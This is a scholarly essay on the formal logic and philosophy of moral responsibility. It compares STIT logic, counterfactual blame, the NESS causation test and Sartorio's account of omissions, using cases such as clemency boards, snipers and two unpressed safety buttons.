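Groups make the logic much harder. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that with three or more agents, no algorithm can decide for every formula about groups whether it is true in some model. They also prove that no finite list of axiom schemes, used with the ordinary rules of inference, yields all the valid formulas. By contrast, eight axioms are enough for Naumov and Tao's logic of blame for coalitions.

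Their proof uses groups that contain everyone but one agent, which on the panel are the pairs of judges. Operators for these groups can express every smaller group's agency, because in group STIT Cstit<sub>J∩K</sub>φ is equivalent to Cstit<sub>J</sub>Cstit<sub>K</sub>φ. For example, the first judge sees to the sentence if and only if the first and second judges see to it that the first and third see to it. In the unanimous vote the first judge does not see to the sentence, because the first two judges leave open a history on which the third votes against, and there the first and third do not guarantee the sentence. Fixing everyone's choice but one is like moving along one axis of a grid. With three agents the grid has three dimensions, and logicians already knew that the logic of such grids has neither a decision procedure nor a finite set of axioms.

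We can still work out who saw to what in a particular case, because the negative results concern laws that cover all models, including those in which agents have unlimited numbers of options. In *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013) translate group STIT into a decidable logic, assuming that the number of choices is bounded. A panel of judges who can only vote for or against satisfies that assumption.

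### Knowledge, intention and duty

The clemency board saw to the death of an innocent person, but it did not know that the prisoner was innocent. Several logicians have extended STIT to distinguish seeing to an outcome knowingly from doing so unknowingly.

Naumov and Tao (2021), in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, build knowledge into the definition. An agent is responsible for seeing to φ only if the agent knows, at the time of acting, that the action will make φ true. Under this definition, the board is responsible for the prisoner's death but not for the death of an innocent person. Naumov and Tao also change the negative condition. They considered requiring that φ was avoidable, that the agent knew it was avoidable, or that the agent did not know it was unavoidable, and they chose the last, which is the weakest. Someone who shoots a terminally ill person without knowing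 of the illness then counts as seeing to the death, even if the victim was certain to die.

They illustrate the knowledge requirement with a firing squad. If every rifle is loaded, each shooter who aims and fires knows that the shot will kill, so each sees to the death, though none could have prevented it alone. If some rifles contain blanks and nobody knows which, no shooter knows that firing will kill the prisoner, so none of them sees to the death. This is a poor reason to clear the shooters, though it may describe how the blanks ease their consciences. A US Army procedure of 1947 called for eight rifles, with blanks in one to three of them. Each shooter therefore knows that the chance of firing a lethal shot is at least five in eight, and a definition that requires certainty gives that chance no weight.

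Naumov and Tao credit an earlier STIT logic by Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) with distinguishing what an agent knows before acting, while acting and after the outcome. Active responsibility in that logic is the same notion as Naumov and Tao's knowledge-based seeing to it. Lorini, Longin and Mayor applied their analysis to individuals, collectives and emotions.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, keep the ingredients apart instead. For an agent *a*, they distinguish three kinds of active responsibility:

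- *causal*, Cstit<sub>a</sub>φ: the agent saw to φ;
- *informational*, K<sub>a</sub>Cstit<sub>a</sub>φ: the agent knew that it was seeing to φ;
- *motivational*, I<sub>a</sub>Cstit<sub>a</sub>φ: the agent intended to see to φ.

The board is causally but not informationally responsible for the death of an innocent person. It may be responsible in both ways if the outcome is described simply as "the prisoner dies". Distinguishing the two kinds of responsibility lets a critic say exactly what the board did and did not do knowingly, whereas Naumov and Tao's definition gives a single yes or no.

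Each kind of responsibility also has a passive form for omissions. The passive form of causal responsibility is φ ∧ ¬Cstit<sub>a</sub>¬φ, meaning that φ happened and the agent did not prevent it by seeing to ¬φ. The second condition adds nothing to the first, because whatever an agent sees to is true, so nobody can have seen to ¬φ if φ happened. If the governor refuses clemency, a board that supported it is therefore passively responsible for the death, and so is every other agent in the model. Duties are needed to distinguish between these agents. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign praise and blame only where the agent ought to have seen to something, and blame is greatest if the agent knowingly and intentionally failed to do so.

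It is less clear what the board and the governor ought to have brought about. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon 2020) formalises ten readings of the principle that people ought to do only what they can. On one reading, an agent ought to bring about φ only if one of the agent's choices would guarantee φ. The governor then had no duty to keep the prisoner alive, since none of the governor's choices would have guaranteed it. On a weaker reading, φ only has to be possible, and *h*₄ makes the prisoner's survival possible. The paper does not choose between the readings. A critic of the governor can avoid the dispute by saying that the governor had a duty to support the petition, which the governor could certainly have done.

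### Whether one form of responsibility defines the other

The river case is the reverse of the clemency case. If both factories dump 10 kg, both are counterfactually responsible for the dead fish, but neither sees to their death, because neither factory's waste would kill the fish on its own. So neither form of responsibility implies the other. A logic still might not need both operators, since a more complicated formula containing one might express the other.

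For agents who choose simultaneously, Naumov and Tao found that this works in one direction. With B<sub>a</sub>φ for "*a* is counterfactually responsible for φ", the equivalence is:

B<sub>a</sub>φ ↔ φ ∧ Dstit<sub>a</sub>¬Dstit<sub>a</sub>¬φ.

In words, φ is true, and the agent saw to it that the agent did not see to the absence of φ. If the uncle at the yellow light had driven on, he would have seen to it that there was no collision. By braking, he saw to it that he did not see to that. The cars collided, so both conditions hold and he is counterfactually responsible.

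The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose φ happened and the agent had an action that would have ruled it out. The actual action did not rule φ out, so throughout the actual cell the agent does not see to ¬φ. With the preventing action, the agent would have seen to ¬φ, so both conditions for the outer "sees to it" hold. Conversely, if the right-hand side is true, the negative condition on the outer operator requires some possible play in which the agent sees to ¬φ. The action in that play would have prevented φ.

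The board has no such action. There is no history on which it alone sees to the prisoner's survival, so "the board does not see to the prisoner's survival" is inevitable. Nobody sees to what is inevitable, so the formula is false, which is the correct result.

The reverse definition, of seeing to it in terms of blame, is impossible, and Naumov and Tao prove this with a single agent. Alice has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, and *p* is the statement that the game ends in a certain outcome. Action *a* always makes *p* true, while *c* leaves it to chance. In one game *b* works like *a*, and in another it works like *c*. If Alice chooses *b* and *p* comes true, she saw to *p* in the first game but was merely lucky in the second. Yet every formula built from blame and what Alice knew beforehand has the same truth value in both cases. Blame depends on whether *some* available action would have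 ruled the outcome out, and Alice has the same kinds of action available in both games. The difference is the kind she took, which a logic of blame cannot express. In *Counterfactual and seeing-to-it responsibilities in strategic games*, Naumov and Tao (2023) confirm the result and give a complete logic for seeing to it together with knowledge before the act.

A logician who wants a single operator should therefore start from "seeing to it", at least when everyone chooses at once. This conclusion is about what formulas can express, not about whether seeing to an outcome is the better ground for blame.

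### If the board decides first

In practice, clemency boards usually decide before the governor. In Montana in 2014, the board considered a petition from Barry Beach, whom a court had sentenced thirty years earlier to 100 years in prison for murder. The governor could grant or refuse clemency only if the board recommended it. As Shi and Naumov note, the table is the same whichever party goes first, so no definition based on the table alone can distinguish the two procedures. But the order matters, because a governor who refuses after a favourable recommendation could have freed Beach, and is counterfactually responsible for his staying in prison.

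Seeing to it is harder to define when agents act in turn. Shi requires three things of an agent who is responsible for seeing to φ:

- at the start, the agent had a strategy that would guarantee φ;
- the agent still had such a strategy at every later point on the path that events took;
- the agent's own choice removed the last possibility that φ would be false.

Without the last requirement, a governor who secretly planned to refuse would be responsible even if the board denied the petition and he never had to decide. The other requirements rule out undeserved credit. Shi describes a doctor who has a cure that is certain to work, but leaves a patient in danger of death unattended for six days and treats the patient only on the seventh. The treatment removed the last possibility of death, but the patient might have died on any of the previous six days.

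If the board denies Beach's petition, the board sees to his staying in prison. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor sees to it. If both agree, nobody sees to Beach's release, since neither could have guaranteed it at the start. But both are counterfactually responsible for his release because either could have blocked it.

Shi proves that when agents act in turn, neither form of responsibility can define the other. The equivalence that Naumov and Tao found therefore does not carry over, and a logic of such procedures needs both operators. Together they leave no responsibility gap when there are only two agents and each knows what the other has done. One agent's choice removed the last possibility of avoiding the outcome. If that agent could guarantee the outcome throughout, that agent saw to it. Otherwise, the *other* agent could at some point have guaranteed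 that it would not happen, and is counterfactually responsible. A gap can arise when two agents choose simultaneously. In matching pennies, for example, neither player sees to a mismatch or is counterfactually responsible for it.

Adding a third agent can again leave nobody responsible. In December 2014, a bill in the Montana legislature proposed to let the governor grant clemency without the board's support. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied Beach's petition. Neither the governor nor the legislature would have been responsible, because the governor would have had no say, and the legislature could not have guaranteed Beach's release by passing a bill that still let the governor refuse. The board would not have been responsible either, because at the start, with the bill still pending, it could not guarantee that Beach would stay in prison. This last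 verdict is hard to defend, since the board's denial would have kept Beach in prison just as surely as if nobody had proposed the bill. In fact, the Montana House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.

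## Two snipers who both fire

Two snipers fire at the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. This case has the same table as the case of the clemency board and the governor, so neither sniper is counterfactually responsible, but each sees to the death. Braham and van Hees also hold both snipers responsible, but for a reason that still applies when no single person's action was enough to produce the outcome.

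The 2009 draft of Braham and van Hees's theory makes autonomous choice, one of their three conditions for responsibility, easy to meet. Agents need only have consistent aims and choose in light of them. Their *Responsibility in Games* (2010) also requires that agents can plan and tell right from wrong. The snipers satisfy both versions, so whether they are responsible depends on the other two conditions, causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

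### The NESS condition

Braham and van Hees test for causation with the *NESS condition*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré stated the idea in 1959, and the legal theorist Richard Wright later developed it. An action counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. In a game form, the conditions are the agents' actions. Agent *i* is a cause of A if there is a group T, with *i* among its members, such that:

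- what the members of T actually did guarantees A, whatever everyone else does;
- what the members of T other than *i* did does not guarantee A.

In symbols, π(s<sub>T</sub>) ⊆ A and π(s<sub>T−{i}</sub>) ⊄ A. Here s<sub>T</sub> is the actions the members of T took, π(s<sub>T</sub>) is the set of outcomes that could follow from those actions, and A is a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the victim dies.

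To check whether Sniper 1 is a cause, let T contain only him. His shot guarantees the death. Removing him leaves T empty, and the empty group does not guarantee the death, since both snipers might have held fire. Sniper 1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Sniper 2.

Suppose that three people walking in the woods find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two people are enough to lift it, but all three do. No single lifter sees to the rescue, because one person can't lift the trunk, and the rescue would have succeeded if any one of them had not helped. But each lifter is a NESS cause, because each belongs to a pair that guarantees the rescue, and neither member of the pair could guarantee it alone. The test fails if T contains all three, since two are still enough after one leaves, but the definition requires only that some group pass.

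The NESS condition includes the tests from the earlier cases as special cases. It amounts to seeing to the outcome if T contains only the agent, and to being a but-for cause if T contains everyone, because the outcome then depends on the agent given what all the others did. So anyone who saw to an outcome, or could have prevented it, is also a NESS cause of it. The lifters show that someone can be a NESS cause of an outcome without having seen to it or been able to prevent it.

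### Avoidance potential

An agent can be a cause of an outcome without being responsible for it. The NESS condition implies that the agent could have acted in a way that might have changed the outcome, but perhaps only if the others had done things they would never do. Braham and van Hees therefore compare an agent's options by their *avoidance potential*. In the draft, an option's avoidance potential is the number of feasible combinations of the others' actions in which taking that option would not make the agent a cause of the outcome. A combination is feasible if it belongs to an equilibrium, roughly a combination of everyone's actions that rational agents with those preferences might reach.

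Suppose Sniper 2 is certain to fire, because he wants to shoot the victim himself whatever Sniper 1 does. There is then only one feasible combination to consider, in which Sniper 2 fires:

- If Sniper 1 fires, he is a cause of the death, so firing has an avoidance potential of 0.
- If Sniper 1 holds fire, he is not a cause. Any group that guarantees the death must include Sniper 2, whose shot guarantees it without Sniper 1's help. Holding fire therefore has an avoidance potential of 1.

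An agent is responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it and had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. Sniper 1 meets both conditions. He can't object that he was just as determined to shoot as Sniper 2, because feasibility limits only what the others might do.

The version of the theory published in *Mind* in 2012 replaces the count with a probability. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define an option's avoidance potential as the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it would not make the agent a cause. They apply this to two friends who have arranged to meet but forgotten to say where. If each is equally likely to go to Grand Central Station or Café Central, both options have an avoidance potential of ½, and neither friend is responsible for the failed meeting. But suppose one friend thought the other 90% likely to choose the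 café and went to the station anyway. The station then has an avoidance potential of 0.1 and the café 0.9, so that friend is responsible. Counting combinations would not show this difference, since each option avoids the failure in exactly one.

### Why being a cause matters more than the outcome

If avoidance potential measured the chance that the victim survives, both of Sniper 1's options would score 0 and he would escape responsibility. So would Sniper 2, if Sniper 1 was equally certain to fire. Braham and van Hees prevent this result by asking only whether the agent could have avoided being a cause. They acknowledge that this presupposes a view of our duties more demanding than Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad when we can do so without a comparable moral sacrifice. They think Sniper 1 should have held fire even though he could not have prevented the death.

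One of Braham and van Hees's own examples raises a difficulty for their definition. Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends, but one prefers a Bob Dylan concert and the other will go to the wedding only if all three go. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend instead. Braham and van Hees say that she may blame herself for missing the wedding, but that she is not responsible for the three friends' not being there together, because going together was never feasible. Their definition implies that she is responsible, because her going to the cinema guaranteed that the three would not be at the wedding together, and she would not have been a cause of this if she had gone to the wedding alone. Like Sniper 1, Joan could not change the outcome but could have avoided contributing to it. Blaming the sniper but excusing Joan requires a further difference between them, such as the fact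 that shooting at people is wrong.

Swenson defends the opposite view in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, arguing that luck can affect *which* events someone is responsible for, but not *how* responsible that person is. On this view, each sniper can be as blameworthy as a sniper who kills alone, even though neither is responsible for the death. The view explains why it seems wrong to let them off, while keeping the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided.

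Rewarding people for staying out of things also raises a practical worry. Sniper 1 cannot excuse himself by saying "If I don't do it, someone else will", since he can leave the killing to Sniper 2. But McHugh (2020) points out in the lecture slides *Moral Responsibility* that the person who takes over may do more harm, and gives Norway's oil industry as an example. Someone who steps aside for this reason may avoid being a cause but make things worse.

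### The carjacked driver

A carjacker tells a driver that he will use the car for a bank robbery, and threatens to kill him unless he hands it over. The driver complies, and the robbers injure innocent people. The driver contributed to the robbery, and refusing would have had a higher avoidance potential. His choice was also autonomous in the draft's weak sense, since giving in to a threat can be perfectly rational. The requirement of reasonableness excuses him, because refusing would have put his life at risk and nobody could reasonably demand that.

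Braham and van Hees call an action *eligible* if one may reasonably demand it, and only eligible alternatives count against an agent. Whether an action is eligible can depend on what others are doing. Lying may normally be ineligible, for example, but become eligible when only a lie would prevent a serious wrong. The theory doesn't supply a standard of eligibility, so people who agree on the definition and on all the facts can still disagree about who is responsible. Braham and van Hees's treatment of committee votes, for instance, depends on whether it is reasonable to vote insincerely.

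### The assassin who never shot

The NESS condition gives a wrong answer when one agent's plan depends on what another does. In an example from the draft, Assassin 1 can poison the victim in the morning, and the poison would kill him by late afternoon. By early afternoon, Assassin 2 can tell from small physical signs whether the victim has been poisoned, and can then shoot him. Assassin 2 has four strategies: always shoot, never shoot, shoot only if the victim has been poisoned, or shoot only if he has not.

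Suppose Assassin 2 plans to shoot only if Assassin 1 doesn't poison the victim. Assassin 1 gives the poison, so Assassin 2 doesn't shoot. But Assassin 2's plan guaranteed the death whatever Assassin 1 did, so it passes the NESS test with T containing Assassin 2 alone. He could also have planned never to shoot, which has a higher avoidance potential. If that was a reasonable alternative, the definition makes him responsible for a poisoning in which he took no part.

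Braham and van Hees agree that Assassin 2 is not a cause. They recommend applying the test to the actions people actually performed, using a tree of successive choices instead of a table, but they do not develop this proposal.

The problem became more pressing in 2012 because Braham and van Hees analyzed Frankfurt's example, which the draft mentions only in passing. Black, who will step in only if Jones does not act, has the same kind of plan as Assassin 2. In a version where Jones poisons Smith, and Black would otherwise have made Jones shoot him, the NESS test counts both Jones and Black as causes of Smith's death. According to the philosopher Sander Beckers in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Braham and van Hees admit that their test can't handle conditional plans, but say this doesn't matter here because the question is whether Jones is responsible. Beckers answers that a theory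 can't be defended by looking only at its sensible results.

Treating Black's intervention as a fixed rule of the game, instead of something he chooses, creates a different problem. Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, points out that the death is then inevitable. Even the empty group guarantees it, so nobody's action is a necessary element of anything, and Jones is not a cause either. Beckers also objects to the published paper's remark that nothing in Frankfurt's discussion rules out complete information, because he considers Jones's ignorance of Black crucial to the example.

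### A bullet that arrives too late

Beckers objects more generally that the games Braham and van Hees use cannot represent how an action brings about its result. Their outcome function maps the agents' choices directly to the outcome and leaves out everything in between.

Suppose both snipers fire, but Sniper 1's bullet arrives slightly earlier. The victim collapses, and Sniper 2's bullet misses. Beckers says that Sniper 2 did not cause the death and is not responsible for it, although firing was still blameworthy. But the table is the same as when both bullets hit, so both snipers count as causes under the game-form test. Drawing a tree of decisions does not help by itself, because the difference arises after both have fired. Beckers allows that games in tree form might still be able to represent indirect causes.

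He uses a *causal model* instead, which gives an equation for each event. Let F₁ and F₂ mean that the snipers fire, H₁ and H₂ that their bullets hit, and D that the victim dies:

- H₁ = F₁
- H₂ = F₂ ∧ ¬H₁
- D = H₁ ∨ H₂

Beckers applies the NESS condition to each link in the chain. Sniper 1's shot causes H₁, and H₁ causes D. Sniper 2's bullet never hits, so no chain connects his shot to the death.

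This creates a new problem if Sniper 1 holds fire and Sniper 2 kills the victim. Because H₁ is false, Sniper 2's bullet can hit, so a chain runs from Sniper 1's *not* firing, through H₁ and H₂, to D. To avoid counting this restraint as a cause of death, Beckers adds that an action is a cause only if some alternative would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. Firing would have caused the death along the path from F₁ through H₁ to D, which is part of the longer path, so holding fire is not a cause. Firing still counts as a cause, because the path from holding fire includes the extra step H₂.

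In the 2019 slides, Beckers reports that Braham and van Hees replied to his criticism by agreeing that responsibility requires actual causation and not just their version of NESS. They proposed using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition, but maintained that the game-theoretic test was good enough for the examples they discussed. Beckers would rather keep the NESS condition and formalise it properly. He later criticised Halpern's modified definition with another shooting case, in which a gang leader orders the obedient members to join him in a murder and they all fire at once. Under that definition, only the leader is a cause, although any one of the shots would have killed the victim.

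It is sometimes right to ignore the events in between. In an example from McHugh, a company policy passes only if the chair and the chief executive both vote yes. Both vote no. The secretary opens the chief executive's envelope first and so never opens the chair's, and the rejection bankrupts the company. The chair's unread vote can hardly have caused this, but the chair still seems responsible, since the order of opening was arbitrary. The game form gives this result, whereas tracing the chain of events would clear the chair, as it clears the slower sniper. McHugh suggests that responsibility requires only that, for all the agents knew, they might have been a cause. That requirement would not clear the slower sniper either, if he didn't know which bullet would arrive first.

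Beckers also rejects the aim of minimising one's chance of being a cause. In his example, a bomb has two switches and three detonators. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2, who controls switch 2, thinks there is a 60% chance that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1.

| Assassin 2's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that the choice is a cause |
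|---|---|---|
| Turn switch 2 on | 100% | 40% |
| Leave switch 2 off | 60% | 60% |

Leaving switch 1 off can be a cause of the explosion because the detonator that depends only on that switch can then work. Turning the switch on therefore has the higher avoidance potential, even though it makes the explosion certain.

But these figures depend on tracing causes through the detonators. In a game form, the bomb explodes if at least one switch is on, so the table is the same as in the two snipers case. Turning switch 2 on is then always a cause and leaving it off never is, so Braham and van Hees's own theory correctly holds Assassin 2 responsible. The example is a problem for someone who accepts Beckers's improved account of causation but keeps Braham and van Hees's measure of avoidance.

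Beckers therefore changes both. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent caused it and, by the agent's own estimate, had an alternative that would have made the outcome less likely. As a tie-breaker, an alternative that would have left the outcome equally likely still counts if it would have made the agent less likely to be a cause. Assassin 2 is responsible by the main test, since leaving the switch off would have reduced the chance of an explosion. The snipers are responsible by the tie-breaker when both bullets hit and each sniper was certain that the other would fire.

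## Two safety buttons that nobody pressed

A dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless someone seals the room within seconds. To seal it, two workers, A and B, who are in separate rooms, must press their buttons at the same moment. Both are in charge of accident prevention and know what they are supposed to do, but they have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes.

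The case comes from Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004). It has the same table as the two snipers, because only one action profile avoids the harm and it requires both agents. In the game form, each worker therefore sees to the explosion and is a NESS cause of it, though neither is counterfactually responsible. Sartorio agrees that both are responsible but argues that neither caused the explosion. If she is right, agents can be responsible for an outcome they didn't cause, and Braham and van Hees are wrong to include causation among their three conditions for responsibility.

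### Responsible without being a cause

Sartorio argues against the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only because something they did or failed to do caused it. She restricts the principle to outcomes in the outside world, such as deaths and explosions. If it also covered people's own actions, they could be responsible for an action only if an earlier action of theirs had caused it, and so on without end. The restricted principle is attractive because it explains why someone whose shot misses is not responsible for a death that another shooter caused.

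Her argument compares the original case with a variant in which nobody is in the second room. A machine is set to press B's button, but the button sticks. A, who doesn't know this, goes on reading as before. The argument runs:

1. When both workers fail to press, A is responsible for the explosion.
2. When B's button is stuck, A's failure to press does not cause the explosion.
3. If A's failure does not cause the explosion when B's button is stuck, it does not cause it when B decides not to press.
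4. So when both workers fail to press, A's failure does not cause the explosion.
5. Nothing else that A did or failed to do caused it.
6. So A is responsible for an outcome that A did not cause.

Sartorio defends premise 1 by arguing that if B's failure excused A, then A's failure would equally excuse B. Both would then be excused for a disaster that their wrongs together led to. A stuck button is different because it is the sort of accident that can make a wrongdoer lucky. She compares it to the case of someone who ignores a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have prevented any rescue. He is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for the death.

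Premise 2 is plausible because pressing A's button would have achieved nothing. One could still call A's failure to press it a cause, because pressing it would have prevented the explosion if B's button had worked. But by that reasoning, a doctor who doesn't operate on an inoperable tumour causes the patient's death. Sartorio thinks the reasoning would make any omission a cause of anything that followed. In her example, she didn't carry an umbrella to work in Wisconsin, and a friend's plant died in Argentina the next day. Her omission would count as a cause because the plant would have lived if she had carried an umbrella and a man called Larry had been disposed to fly out and water the plant whenever she did.

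To support premise 3, she imagines two rocks hitting a window together, one thrown by a person and the other by either a second person or an automatic catapult. Who or what threw the second rock doesn't affect whether the first helped to break the window. Likewise, whether a person or a machine left B's button unpressed shouldn't affect what A caused.

### A failure that belongs to both

If neither worker's failure caused the explosion, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio proposes that the cause was the failure to press both buttons, which occurs whenever at least one worker doesn't press. In the circumstances, the explosion happens in exactly those cases. She compares this to a concertgoer whose neighbour thinks him rude because he doesn't clap. His failure to bring both hands together causes the neighbour's belief, and it would be odd to blame the left hand or the right.

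A's failure to press guarantees the joint failure, but it doesn't follow that A's failure is a cause if the joint failure is. Sartorio gives a counterexample to this inference. Suzy cries because she has just learned that her grandfather will die someday. She doesn't know that he has just died. His death guarantees that he was mortal, and his mortality made her cry, but his death did not.

She therefore replaces the old principle with a weaker one, under which people are responsible for an outcome only because they are responsible for something that caused it. This cause can be a failure they share with others. A and B are each responsible for the joint failure, which caused the explosion, so each is responsible for the explosion. She does not say how to distribute the responsibility between them.

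This leaves it unclear how A becomes responsible for the joint failure. Guaranteeing it can't be enough, because A's inaction also guarantees it when B's button is stuck, and Sartorio thinks A is not responsible in that case. She again distinguishes the cases on the grounds that the joint failure in the original case depends entirely on human wrongdoing, but she leaves open why a mechanical fault should make such a difference. Her new principle is compatible with A being responsible, but most of the support for that verdict still comes from the thought that two wrongs can't cancel out.

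Some philosophers also object to causes that contain an "or", such as "A did not press or B did not press". Sartorio (2023), in *A good cause*, replies that ordinary omissions raise the same problem, since someone who fails to rescue a child may be reading, dancing or eating ice cream. But if such causes are allowed everywhere, they could displace ordinary ones. When Suzy's rock breaks a window just before Billy's arrives, Suzy's throw is the cause, even though the window would have survived only if neither had thrown. Sartorio therefore appeals to a joint cause only when no individual contribution explains the outcome.

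### Blame only for not pressing

One can reject premise 1. In *Four Friendly Critics* (2012), the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends the view that if each of two omissions would have been enough for a harm, neither person is responsible for it. He also denies that absences can be causes. One can accept this and still blame A and B for not pressing their buttons.

If Swenson is right that luck doesn't affect how responsible people are, this reply still allows A to be exactly as blameworthy as a worker whose failure to press a single button caused an explosion. The two wrongs would remove responsibility for the explosion without making anyone less blameworthy, which is much easier to accept than the result Sartorio warns against.

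But this still means that no individual is responsible for an explosion that two people could easily have averted. One possible reply is that the pair is responsible although neither member is, but Sartorio doubts that this ever happens. Even if it does, she thinks the usual examples involve members who each have an excuse, such as having been brought up to regard an unjust practice as natural, and A and B have no such excuse.

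### Whether the omissions were causes after all

Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, keeps the principle that responsibility for an outcome requires causing it, and rejects premise 3. For Whittle, whether one thing causes another depends on the causal model we use, and a good model varies only what could seriously have been otherwise. B might easily have decided to press, and it was B's job to do so, so we may ask what would have happened if B had pressed. The explosion would then have depended on A, so A's failure is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. In the jammed case, we hold the jam fixed because a jammed button is unlikely to free itself. A's failure then makes no difference and is not a cause. Whittle can answer the umbrella example with the same restriction, since nobody takes Larry's strange disposition seriously.

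Whittle also denies that the important difference is between people and machines. If a shark might have attacked a rescuer but probably wouldn't have, because it was old and well fed, someone who ignores the drowning child seems responsible for the death, even though the obstacle is natural. A also seems responsible if B's button had a 30% chance of working right up to the explosion.

STIT gives matching results. If the jam is already settled when A decides, the explosion is inevitable, so A does not see to it. If the second button might still work, or B can still choose to press it, A's inaction guarantees an avoidable explosion, so A sees to it. A logician who treats seeing to an outcome as a way of causing it therefore has an independent reason to reject premise 3.

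Whittle's account is less convincing when B is so lazy that B was never going to press the button. Whittle says that A's failure to press is still a cause, because B *should* have pressed. But on this account, if A knows what B is like, A can take B's inaction for granted, and then A's failure is not a cause. Whether A's failure is a cause therefore depends on what A knew. Sartorio holds that knowledge is irrelevant to causation, and it seems simpler to say that A's knowledge is an excuse.

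Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, offers a way to count A's failure as a cause whether or not it changed the outcome. On this account, an act can help cause a harm by bringing it closer to happening, as long as it was possible for the harm not to happen. If A had pressed, the plant would have been one press away from safety instead of two. The agent is then to blame only if the outcome happened because they didn't care enough, which seems true of someone who prefers to finish a magazine.

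### Why failing to press might differ from shooting

Since the buttons and the snipers have the same table, anyone who reasons from the table alone must treat them alike. The legal theorist A. M. Honoré treated such cases alike on intuitive grounds, as Sartorio notes. He thought it equally clear that two huntsmen who shoot the same person are each responsible for the death, and that two contractors who each fail to deliver essential supplies are each responsible for the delay.

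Sartorio agrees about responsibility but thinks that actions and omissions differ in what they cause. In her doctoral thesis, *The Causal and the Moral* (2003), she argues that this difference is why they make people responsible under different conditions. Whittle quotes a later version of the claim, on which responsibility for an action can pass to an outcome that would have occurred anyway, but responsibility for an omission cannot. Suppose Elizabeth destroys a city with a missile, and Carla would have launched one if Elizabeth had not. Elizabeth is responsible for the destruction, although she could not have prevented it. The man who ignored the drowning child also could not have prevented the death, because of the sharks, but he is not responsible for it.

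Whittle treats the two buttons as a counterexample to this asymmetry, since A seems responsible for an explosion that would have occurred even if A had pressed. But Sartorio can answer that A is responsible for the explosion through being responsible for the *joint* failure, without which there would have been no explosion. Her two claims are therefore consistent, though anyone who rejects joint causes must give up one of them.

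*A good cause* gives a reason for the causal difference. A physical process runs from each shot in a firing squad to the victim's injuries. No process runs from an omission to anything, so an omission can explain an outcome only through what would have happened without it. If A alone had pressed, no process would have averted the explosion, because that required both workers to press.

But the line does not fall exactly between actions and omissions. In another of Sartorio's examples, a runaway trolley would derail on a broken track before reaching a trapped man. One person diverts it onto a side track that rejoins the main line, while another independently repairs the break. The trolley kills the man. Either action alone would have been a cause of his death, but Sartorio argues that when both occur, each deprives the other of its effect, much as the two omissions do. A game form cannot represent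 how this case differs from the case of the snipers, just as it could not represent the bullet that arrived too late.

### What it takes to refrain

STIT offers a different way to describe what the workers failed to do. It distinguishes refraining from merely not doing. In Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, the example is d'Artagnan, whose father tells him never to sell his old yellow horse. To obey, d'Artagnan must see to it that he does not see to the sale. In general, an agent *i* refrains from seeing to φ when this formula is true:

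Dstit<sub>i</sub>¬Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ.

The outer operator excludes things that were never up to the agent. A student who stays at home doesn't see to it that it rains, but she isn't refraining from making it rain either, since she couldn't have done so. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes, uses this example to show why ¬Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ alone is too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* gives an alternative account, which it traces to Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963, on which refraining means being able to do something and not doing it:

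¬Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ◇Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ.

Here ◇ means "on at least one history through this moment". The two formulas are equivalent in STIT, so an agent can refrain from seeing to something only if the agent could have seen to it.

Let *s* mean "the explosion is averted". Four histories pass through the moment at which the workers decide:

- *h*₁: neither presses, and *s* is false;
- *h*₂: only A presses, and *s* is false;
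- *h*₃: only B presses, and *s* is false;
- *h*₄: both press, and *s* is true.

In fact, neither presses, so the actual history is *h*₁. Whether A refrains from averting the explosion depends on A's two choice cells:

1. If A does not press, the cell is {*h*₁, *h*₃}, and *s* is false on both histories.
2. If A presses, the cell is {*h*₂, *h*₄}, and *s* is false on *h*₂.
3. So neither choice guarantees *s*, and Dstit<sub>A</sub>*s* is false on all four histories.
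4. It is therefore inevitable that A does not see to *s*. Since nobody sees to what is inevitable, Dstit<sub>A</sub>¬Dstit<sub>A</sub>*s* is false.

A does not refrain from averting the explosion, and by the same reasoning neither does B. Each refrains only from pressing a button.

Each of the pair's choice cells contains one history. On *h*₄ the pair sees to *s*, because *s* is true there and false elsewhere. On *h*₁ the pair does not see to *s*, and its choice guarantees this. The negative condition is also satisfied, because the pair does see to *s* on *h*₄, so Dstit<sub>{A,B}</sub>¬Dstit<sub>{A,B}</sub>*s* is true on *h*₁. The pair therefore refrains from averting the explosion, and in this sense a group can omit something that none of its members omits.

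This also explains why the pair is counterfactually responsible but neither worker is individually. Naumov and Tao's equivalence holds that an agent or group is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if and only if the outcome occurred and they refrained from preventing it.

The pair also refrains on *h*₂ and *h*₃, where one worker pressed. Its refraining therefore occurs on the same three histories as Sartorio's joint failure, and both can involve a member who did everything right.

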